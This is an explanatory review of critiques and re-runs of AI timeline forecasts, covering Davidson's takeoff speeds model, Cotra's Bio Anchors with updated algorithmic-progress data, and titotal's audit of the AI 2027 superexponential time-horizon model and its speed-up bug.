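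The critic accepted this as a fact about the model. But a user can widen the gap without changing any other input, while in reality whatever slows takeoff may affect the other inputs too. For example, if organisations find AI very hard to fit into their work, takeoff slows down, but research also stays more dependent on the tasks that people still do. Companies may also refuse to pay for AI that needs a lot of computation for each task.

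To represent such a world, the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude and kept the requirement for full automation at 10^36. The critic also made AI labour a worse substitute for human labour in research, and no longer let running the AI for longer make up for a smaller training run. Full automation then came later than in Davidson's best guess, even though takeoff was slower. Under Davidson's formula, automating half of research could give at most an eightfold speed-up, and the change to substitution lowers that limit to about three and a half.

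Davidson's rule therefore holds in the real world only if, for a given training requirement, the causes of a slow takeoff are independent of the causes of late AGI. He didn't argue that they are, though he did let some inputs vary together in his simulations, including the training requirement and the gap. The critic's example also depends a good deal on removing longer thinking, which delays AGI by about five years by Davidson's own estimate and doesn't necessarily follow from slow adoption. But the example still shows that a reader who comes to expect a slow takeoff should ask why it would be slow before expecting AGI sooner.

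Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard. He had trouble getting a longer takeoff from the model with a training requirement below about 10^38 FLOP. The critic described a world in which AI automates the easy tasks, good data is lacking for the others, and investors pull out. Takeoff could then be long even if the compute requirement were modest. The model doesn't account for data, so its failure to produce this outcome is little evidence that the outcome is unlikely. Davidson's personal forecast, which allowed for some of what the model omits, gave a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than ten years. The chance was smaller in the simulations, where the 80th percentile was 7.6 years.

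The critic's last technical objection is that the model counts the tasks of the early 2020s, but automation tends to create new ones, and AI may be bad at some of them. Davidson suggested that users who expect this should include the new tasks in the training requirement and make the automated tasks count for less. But the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate, so users would have to forecast much of the answer before they could enter the input. The critic thought that anyone who expects many new tasks of this kind would do better to set the model aside.

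This fits the critic's general complaint that Davidson discussed his input values at length but said too little about when the equations linking them can be trusted. The critic worried that the report's length, more than 200 pages, and its precise results would lead people to express every disagreement as a change to one of its inputs.

### Kannegieter's case for later dates

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop between AI and research but gave five reasons why it might run more slowly. Davidson encouraged him to publish the review and answered most of it in the comments.

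Kannegieter first argued that problems with data might cause delay. AI-written text is spreading across the internet, and he cited experiments in which models trained on other models' output got worse. Lawsuits and publishers' restrictions could also make good human writing harder to obtain. Davidson agreed that data might cause delay, but thought that AI text made for training could end up better than random internet text. Kannegieter replied that such text would still have to represent the real world accurately, including its rarer cases.

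He also doubted that 2020 models could learn abstract reasoning with any amount of compute. If he was right, 10^36 FLOP would not be enough and the takeoff model's starting assumption would be false. His evidence came from studies of systems available in 2022 and 2023. Davidson expected scale to fix many of those systems' faults, but he conceded that full automation might need new ideas, for example about memory, and that waiting for those ideas could delay it significantly.

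The next objection was to the model's assumptions about economic growth. A firm may replace a worker with an AI that produces less, as long as the AI is cheaper, so automation can add less output than the model implies. Workers who lose their jobs also need time to find other useful work. Davidson strongly agreed that his GDP assumptions were aggressive and unrealistic. He doubted that correcting them would change the dates much, because investment in AI depends more on the share of GDP that people are willing to spend than on GDP itself. But he thought it would make a big difference if slow growth delayed wake-up.

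Only one of Kannegieter's objections produced a new date from the model. It concerned the parallelisation penalty, which the model applies because twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. Some duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Kannegieter thought the penalty should be considerably larger, which would move full automation from 2040 to 2045.

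Davidson conceded that Kannegieter might be right, but defended the smaller penalty for parallel work. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average researcher gets worse, so extra money seems to buy less progress. But Davidson had often set the growth of research based on how fast the number of researchers could rise, without accounting for higher salaries, so the penalty didn't need to account for them either. Copies of an AI also don't get worse as their number increases. Kannegieter accepted that these factors matter, though he told another commenter that rival companies would pursue the same goals even if every researcher had a very capable AI assistant. A different reader pointed out that if AI makes each researcher twice as fast, this adds no parallel work, so the model shouldn't apply the penalty, a correction that would make the forecast dates earlier.

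Finally, Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would cause a 20-month delay. He cited a Metaculus forecast of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Together, these figures imply an average delay of about eight months, much less than the uncertainty already in the simulations.

### What Davidson conceded

Davidson made his most important concession to another commenter, who asked how automation would affect firms' incentives. He called the lack of an answer a significant weakness of the report. In the model, investment speeds up after wake-up because Davidson set it to do so, and no firm ever asks whether a training run will pay for itself. He gave an example of how this could go wrong. AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they could never raise much more than $5 billion for a training run,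 even after wake-up, and takeoff would be slower. (Epoch AI was already working on a model in which investors seek future profits, an approach it later used in GATE.)

Davidson also said that leaving out the cost of data was a significant limitation, and that it was unrealistic for the model to move workers instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. He expected the second problem to matter less for AI research than for the rest of the economy, because AI would probably take over parts of a researcher's job before the whole job. But he defended the equations that relate research spending to progress. The commenter considered the evidence for such growth models weak, and Davidson replied that they fit the data better than the alternatives and that he had given their parameters wide ranges in the simulations.

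None of this seems to have changed the published estimate. Many of the points Davidson conceded were already among the report's listed limitations, including data, firms' incentives and the delay before workers find other tasks. He had adjusted his personal forecast for some of them, and its median takeoff of three years is almost the same as in the simulations. In May 2024, after Kannegieter's review, the Open Philanthropy page still gave 2043 for full automation and about three years for takeoff. A later reviewer of Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

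## Replacing forecast inputs with observed ones: the two compute models re-run

By 2025, researchers could compare some of Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with what had happened since. John Crox, with suggestions from Davidson, put newer figures from Epoch AI into the public version of the takeoff speeds model. In February 2026, Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to explain why Cotra's median date looked about twenty years too late.

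### What Crox changed

Crox made two changes and tried each separately. One updated the growth rates. Epoch AI had estimated that each year the largest training runs used four to five times as much physical compute and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the model's original settings.

Crox's other change was to the estimate of how much AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he put those systems at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, including the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and 100%. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32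 FLOP, whereas Davidson had assumed 10^36.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| The 2.5% guess only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

With both changes, AI reaches 20% automation in 2026 instead of 2036, so takeoff lasts less than three years, compared with about four before.

Crox credited the growth rates with about half of the total shift, but their share appears somewhat smaller in his results. The growth rates bring the date forward by about five years if they go in before the guess, and by only three if they go in after it. The guess accounts for the remaining six years in the first case and eight in the second.

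The distinction matters because the evidence for the 2.5% is thin. METR had found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well on its tasks as a fairly skilled person working for 30 minutes. On RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, late-2024 systems matched people who had roughly four hours, but neither result is a percentage of tasks. Crox did a rough check on the lower figure of 1%, which he thought would imply that a researcher earning $500,000 a year would pay about $500 a month for AI tools. He found that plausible, but 3% or 0.5% would seem to pass the same check.

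The result depends less on the exact percentage than on the size of the gap. If 2024 systems could do only 1% of the tasks, the requirement rises to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, and 12-fold annual growth covers the increase in under five months. Widening the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight adds nearly two years at the same growth rate. The six-order figure is still Davidson's guess from 2023, and Crox had no measurement to replace it.

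Even the growth rates are partly assumed. Epoch AI had measured how fast algorithms improved, but the model's input is the growth rate of research effort. Crox kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of effort brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and calculated that effort must grow 2.4-fold a year to produce the measured improvement of about threefold (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Davidson had assumed growth of about 18%. Slower growth in effort, with a larger gain from each doubling, would fit the same measurement, but AI's help with research would then speed up progress more than it does in Crox's version.

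### How the date became 2030

Crox made his final forecast mostly in spreadsheets, because the website made fine adjustments difficult. He built three scenarios. The central one keeps the assumption that AI could already do 2.5% of research tasks and the gap of six orders of magnitude. It slows the growth of physical compute from 4-fold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, because each leading AI company would otherwise have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next generation of AI. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario assumes that AI could already do 10% of research tasks, narrows the gap to 4.5 orders of magnitude and has no slowdown, so full automation arrives in 2026. The conservative scenario assumes 1%, a gap of eight orders of magnitude and much slower growth, so full automation arrives in about 2035.

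Crox reported a mean of 2030, which is close to the simple average of the three dates, so it is a different kind of number from Davidson's 2043, the median of 10,000 simulations. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. But those numbers alone gave late 2034, and the rest of the shift came from Crox's guess about automation and his choice of scenarios.

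Crox's central scenario had companies training the leading AI of 2027 in data centres worth about $10 billion, but he later agreed that the real ones would very likely cost more. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. If a training run takes only about 5% of a company's compute budget, the run may still cost what Crox expected, but his figures no longer show that the company can afford the rest of its compute.

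### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of compute. Cotra's assumptions imply a largest training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 ($1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar), which he thought was almost exactly right. The large error was the assumption that algorithmic progress would be 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%.

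The image-recognition study Cotra relied on was by Hernandez and Brown. The newest system they tested, from 2019, matched the 2012 system AlexNet with about 44 times less compute. In the study, the compute needed for the same performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing a slower rate of algorithmic progress. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative AI, so that progress would have to come indirectly. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and that she expected many readers to change it.

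Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, she would still have expected 68% a year instead of 200%. Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while many remained at the frontier.

David Schneider-Joseph, who had advised Crox, pointed out that the study also reported faster progress on other tasks, with halving times between 25 days and six months. Most of these tasks were harder and used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A gain of 200% a year means a halving every 7.6 months, so a six-month halving time would have been closer than the one Cotra used. Still, a halving every 25 days would multiply efficiency by about 25,000 in a year, so she had good reason not to extrapolate from that.

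Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if the correction also removes her limit on the total gain. In the simplified run with the medium horizon anchor, AI became affordable in 2046. If efficiency triples every year but can improve only a thousandfold in all, as Cotra assumed for that anchor, the improvement runs out in 2026 and the date moves only to late 2043. Removing the limit as well, while keeping her spending assumptions, moves the date to 2032, so the limit affected the forecast more than the rate did. Six years of tripling gives a factor of 729, so if Epoch AI's rate is right, nearly all the algorithmic improvement she allowed for this century has already happened.

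The 200% figure is uncertain. Some improvements, including the transformer, help large models more than small ones, so tests on small models can understate progress. Others, such as careful tuning of one model, may not carry over to the next, and counting them overstates it. Critics of Epoch AI's method also worry that it mixes up more efficient ways to run existing models with better ways to train new ones. For this reason, Crox assumed a gain of 1.5-fold a year in his conservative scenario, though he thought the methods behind o1 might have raised the rate to 10-fold or more.

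The table shows how much this matters over twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap Alexander thinks the forecast has to cover. Physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year in every row.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the figure comes from | Halving time | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra and Davidson | 32 months | 18 |
| 1.5-fold | Crox's conservative scenario | 21 months | 16 |
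| 1.7-fold | The image classifier study | 16 months | 15 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI | 7.6 months | 12 |
| 10-fold | Crox's suggestion for newer methods | 3.6 months | 8 |

### Two versions of the growth rates

Alexander compares an expected growth in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year with an observed 10.7-fold, while Crox compares 2.5-fold with 12-fold. The observed figures differ only because Crox rounds the growth of physical compute to about 4-fold and Alexander uses 3.6-fold. (That 3.6 has nothing to do with the other one, which is the total Alexander gives for Cotra and Davidson.)

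The expected figures are harder to reconcile. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, Alexander's total implies that physical compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. Davidson's original settings give only about 1.9-fold, from growth in the economy, in the share of the economy spent on chips, and in the share of chips used for training. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 also give 1.9-fold. Including algorithmic improvement brings the total to about 2.5-fold, which is Crox's figure.

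But Cotra expected much faster growth before 2025. Going from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP to 4 × 10^26 in five years requires physical compute alone to grow about 5-fold a year. Her forecast has no single yearly growth rate, and 3.6 lies somewhere between her rates for the early and later years.

Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at the forecast growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at the observed rate of 10.7-fold. With Crox's rates, the times are about 30 and 11 years. The two versions give similar times at the observed rates, but replacing the forecast inputs shortens the time by about ten years in the first version and nineteen in the second.

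### Whether one bad input is the whole story

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one badly estimated input spoiled the result. A critic on LessWrong replied that this is too generous to the method. Rough estimates work because moderate errors partly cancel. If five multiplied inputs are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But one meaningless input can ruin the answer. The critic thought the evolution anchor, made up mostly of nematodes, was such an input, and that readers should also distrust the other anchors because the same process produced them.

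Alexander answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the median. The critic did not accept this, since two absurd numbers can cancel by luck. However, faster growth has made the choice of anchor less important. The lowest and highest medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 23 years to cover at 3.6-fold growth a year but less than 13 years at 10.7-fold.

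Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander shared in *Open Thread 422*. To compare the efficiency of 2020 algorithms with the brain's, Cotra had looked at pairs such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Twenty years of algorithmic progress amounts to about 2.3 orders of magnitude at 30% a year, but 9.5 at 200%. The faster algorithms improve, the less useful an undated comparison is for estimating their efficiency in 2020. Updating the growth rate doesn't fix this. Crox's second change avoids the problem by starting from the AI systems of 2024, but it relies on his guess about what they could do.

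Yudkowsky has since put more of the blame on Open Philanthropy than on Cotra. He argued that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page report full of equations, and will somehow end up giving the job to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. Kokotajlo's experience is some evidence against this. He said he got a median of about 2030 when he put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet, and that working with the model had changed his mind. Yudkowsky answered that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come before the model. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but didn't think he had done so here.

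Alexander also doubted that Cotra had adjusted her inputs to reach a comfortable date, because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020. A commenter replied that her 2022 update shortened the forecast in several other ways, so she must have had room to shorten it earlier. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that she chose her inputs to get a particular date. Her forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2025 wasn't cautious either.

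### Test-time compute and the 2021 prediction

The LessWrong critic also thought that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted had already happened. From 2024, AI companies used much more test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on an answer. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress must have come from something other than more training compute.

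Alexander had written that the change was too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky replied by quoting his 2021 essay, where he said that even a modest advance within deep learning could make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. His example was a better version of mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each input. The quotation supports his account of what he had predicted, and Alexander slightly revised his passage. Yudkowsky also said he had foreseen test-time compute specifically but kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to it, but readers of the essay cannot check this.

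The newer methods may not explain Cotra's error, because Crox's calculation largely leaves them out and his growth rates still bring the date forward by several years. Davidson's model had also let AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, a year before companies relied on this. Another commenter thought the gain from longer thinking was worth about two years of progress but would not continue for long, because very long computations soon cost more than hiring a person.

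### What the re-run can test

Judged against the new data, Cotra and Davidson forecast growth rates well for spending and chips but badly for algorithms. The data can't be used to check how much compute full automation needs, because nobody has observed that amount. Crox estimated it by combining a guess about 2024 with Davidson's guess about the gap. New inputs also can't correct the model's structure. For example, Crox noted that the model has no delay between training an AI and using it, so each improvement feeds into research immediately.

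Alexander remarks that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters. This agreement is weak support for the revised model, because many forecasters have seen the same trends and some learned to think about the subject from Cotra's report. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that will count against her original distribution, which gave such an early date less than a 10% chance, but one event cannot show whether the revised model is sound or was right by chance.

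Some of Crox's scenarios can be disproved sooner. In the aggressive scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee. In the central scenario, AI can do about 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them a year later. Checking those figures requires a way to measure the share of tasks AI can do, which Crox didn't have when he settled on 2.5%.

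## Auditing the code and growth curve of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI 2027 timelines model starts from what AI could do in early 2025, whereas Cotra and Davidson started from the compute that transformative AI or full automation would need. It estimates how long AI will take to reach the level of a "superhuman coder". In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define this milestone as the point when a leading AI company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

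The AI Futures Project offered to pay people who found mistakes. It paid $500 each to Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to a revised model in May 2025, and to a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In June, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the equations, the code and the write-up.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the model's two methods, time horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tests. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half. Lifland guessed ten years, because METR's tests leave out much of what makes real work hard and the people who set the human times weren't the best experts. A working year is 2,000 hours, so ten working years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes,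 or a little over 16 doublings.

The modellers' median for the doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. If doublings keep taking 4.5 months, Lifland's threshold is 73 months away. He gave this exponential case a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the threshold is 37 months away. He gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. The model adds about four months to each case for making the AI fast and cheap enough.

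These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the model then shortens them to account for AI's help with research. In Lifland's median estimates, AI already made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, which AI doesn't speed up, so overall progress with a superhuman coder would be (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024.

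With the median inputs and the original code, this step cuts the exponential case from about 77 months to 40, and the superexponential case from 41 to 21. The model then subtracts about a month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also slows progress from 2029 onward, when the modellers expected investment to grow more slowly. Lifland's median for the whole simulation was August 2027.

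### Adding up the gaps

Lifland had more trust in the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. People who worked for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. The modellers forecast when AI would saturate the benchmark, which they defined as scoring 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how long it would take to close each gap.

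The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates. The table gives the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
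| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this with 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though a sum of medians only roughly approximates the median of the total. The AI research speed-up applies here too. When titotal ran Lifland's version without it, the median date was four years later.

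With this method, Lifland's median was December 2028, Jurkovic's was in 2027 and FutureSearch's was in 2032. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch's overall forecast was about a year later than its median from this method because governments might intervene, and leading companies might have setbacks or might not make a superhuman coder their top priority.

*Comments on AI 2027* argues that lists of gaps have a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. An AI 2027 author replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, but accepted the warning. The last row of the table is meant to cover such gaps. FutureSearch allowed nine months more for them than Lifland did, and neither had data to base the number on.

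### How the curve becomes infinite

Most of the argument was about the superexponential case. The write-up described it in words, so titotal worked out the equation. Call the starting horizon H0, the first doubling time T0, and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. Then n doublings take

T0 + T0(1 − α) + T0(1 − α)^2 + … = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

Setting this equal to the elapsed time t gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T0. After n doublings the horizon is H0 × 2^n, so

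H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero, at t = T0/α, or 45 months for T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1. The early part of the curve is less dramatic, with a horizon of about 38 hours after 24 months, compared with about 10 hours for exponential growth. When titotal used the formula to find the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number. The simulation avoids this because it stops at the threshold for a superhuman coder.

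The next table gives the months of progress needed to reach each modeller's median threshold, before the cost adjustment and the research speed-up.

| α | Horizon becomes infinite | Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 months | Lifland's threshold, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | never | 45 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 36 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 24 | 28 |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. In the exponential case, that difference adds 28 months to the forecast, but at α = 0.10 it adds only eight. So the modellers' disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs matters much less under the superexponential curve.

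The April model fixed α at 0.1, and titotal found it "crazy" that the modellers had allowed for no uncertainty about such an influential input. When Lifland added uncertainty in May, the median moved by only one month. This small shift is consistent with α being important, because values above and below 0.1 pull the median in opposite directions and so mainly affect the width of the forecast.

The starting horizon, H0, had no uncertainty either, and the modellers answered that adding it would make little difference. The table supports this, since a twofold error in H0 adds or removes one doubling, which takes at most 4.5 months.

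### The nanosecond test

The time at which the horizon becomes infinite, T0/α, doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H0. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested this in the simulation by changing H0 from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Both results follow from the formula. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes a constant 4.5 months, these move Lifland's threshold from 73 months away to more than 19 years. On the superexponential curve, the threshold moves only from 37 months away to 45.

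Johnson had made the same complaint in a discussion with Lifland. He argued that the superexponential runs, which had over 40% of the probability, largely determined the median, so the forecast hardly depended on what AI could currently do. He thought such an influential assumption belonged at the front of the write-up instead of in a table. Lifland first replied that the forecast did depend on this, since the median moved to 2035, but he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably for very low starting horizons.

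*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives a fuller answer. The modellers tie the doubling time to a level of ability, so they think anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right.

Their answer is sound but incomplete. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling from 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, then the doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 160 years. A model that follows the modellers' rule therefore responds very strongly to the starting horizon. But the published code didn't follow the rule, and a user who changed one number had no way of knowing that another had to change with it. The test also neither strengthens nor weakens the case for the curve, because the rule assumes that α is 0.1 at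 every level of ability.

### Whether an AI can have an infinite time horizon

The April write-up gave several reasons to expect superexponential growth, and titotal examined them. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training, and Grok 3 after only one. titotal showed that this counts against superexponential growth, because shrinking delays bring release dates closer together and make progress look faster than it was. The modellers withdrew the argument.

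Another reason was the recent fall in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. titotal replied that this could be a one-off gain from training AI to act as an agent, or a move to a new, faster exponential. The modellers now agree that the fall is weak evidence and rely on two conceptual arguments instead.

The stronger of these arguments starts from the definition of a time horizon. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, so that it succeeds at least 80% of the time on all of them, its 80% horizon is infinite. If AI gets that good after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. METR's original paper makes the same argument about AGI.

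titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Taken literally, it seemed to mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time, and even a thousand-year task sounded like work for a superintelligence. (titotal later softened that remark, after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.) The modellers answered that a horizon measures the length of human work an AI can match, so an infinite horizon requires only that the AI's success rate never falls below 80% as tasks get longer. On METR's definition they are right.

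However, being better than people at every length doesn't guarantee 80% success at every length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, as the April write-up noted, so an AI could beat them at every length while its own success rate kept falling. The modellers tried to rule this out with a thought experiment about programmers who work 100 times faster than usual. In the time allowed for one attempt, such a programmer could make 100. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

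The calculation requires the attempts to be independent and the programmer to recognise a success. Both conditions are plausible for finding a bug when there is a good test, but much less so for a ten-year project, where the same blind spot could ruin all 100 attempts and nobody may know for years which one worked. The modellers were unsure about parts of the thought experiment but still thought an infinite horizon substantially more likely than a very large finite one.

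Even if the modellers are right about the end point, their argument doesn't establish when growth must speed up. Lifland estimates that a superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon, and growth could stay close to exponential up to that point and accelerate sharply only afterwards. To justify an earlier acceleration, the modellers need their other argument, which is about skills. They say that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

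titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. An amateur with a tutorial might manage a week-long job, but a year-long one takes somebody with years of experience. Neither side has measurements of how difficulty changes with length.

Lifland checked his intuitions by estimating how hard doublings would be at different lengths, without looking at what his estimates implied for the formula. His estimates for hours and weeks implied an α of about 0.07, and those for weeks and years implied about 0.3. He concluded that the curve bends earlier than he believes it should, and he expects the real acceleration at lengths somewhere between weeks and months. The modellers kept the formula because they found nothing as simple that fitted better. They would now put the probability of superexponential growth above the original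 45%. Their arguments reasonably support that increase, but give little reason to choose this curve or the 10% figure over other forms of acceleration.

The past data aren't enough to choose between the curves either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points and could barely tell the fits apart. Yet by 2030, one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story. Five crossed Jurkovic's threshold between 2026 and 2031, and the sixth never did. The modellers liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted on their own blog.

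### The faulty speed-up

titotal's most consequential finding came from running the model backwards. If AI's help with research grows steadily in the future, the same equation should give sensible values for the past. Instead, the research multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. titotal calculated that this made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

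titotal blamed an unjustified equation. Lifland found that the code didn't do what he had intended. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a multiplier of

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

He had meant only the part above 1 to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

Both versions begin at 1.1 and end at 8.5, so checking the end points would not have revealed the error. To cover 60 months of progress, roughly the median in the time horizon method, the faulty version takes about 31 calendar months and the intended one about 39. In the modellers' full simulations, the error changed the median by nine months.

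In the corrected version, the multiplier approaches 1 further back in time and never falls below it. The modellers found that it roughly matched six people's estimates of how much earlier AI systems had helped. titotal had found that the superexponential time horizon curve fitted the historical data badly and the exponential one passably, but the correction improved the superexponential fit and worsened the exponential one. The modellers called the superexponential curve's good fit largely luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing.

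Both growth curves miss GPT-3 by more than a year. In METR's data, GPT-3, from mid-2020, has an 80% horizon of about two seconds. Counting back from 15 minutes in February 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months puts a two-second horizon in late 2021, while the superexponential curve puts it in mid-2019. The modellers think two seconds is too high for GPT-3, and they give less weight to the earliest models.

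The bug also affects one of Johnson's objections. He thought the modellers had double-counted evidence by using METR's recent speed-up to support the superexponential curve while also assuming that AI was already accelerating research. This was a serious problem under the faulty code, because a 66% gain since 2022 would explain much of the fall in the doubling time. In the corrected code, AI speeds up overall progress in 2025 by only about 5%, which explains almost none of the fall. The two assumptions are then compatible, though the recent speed-up needs another explanation.

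### Differences between the write-up and the code

The benchmark in the benchmarks and gaps method is RE-Bench. The modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and predicted that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. The modellers defended their ceiling by pointing out that METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a fit that levels off near 0.5 must be wrong. This is a good reason to reject titotal's fit, but it also means that the predicted date depended on a guess about the ceiling, since a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5.

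Each forecaster entered a range of dates into the simulation by hand instead of using the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first accused the modellers of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them there and apologised. The modellers agreed that they should have explained this step more clearly and that the RE-Bench stage had little point. They had kept that stage from a version that predated METR's time horizon data, and they later dropped it.

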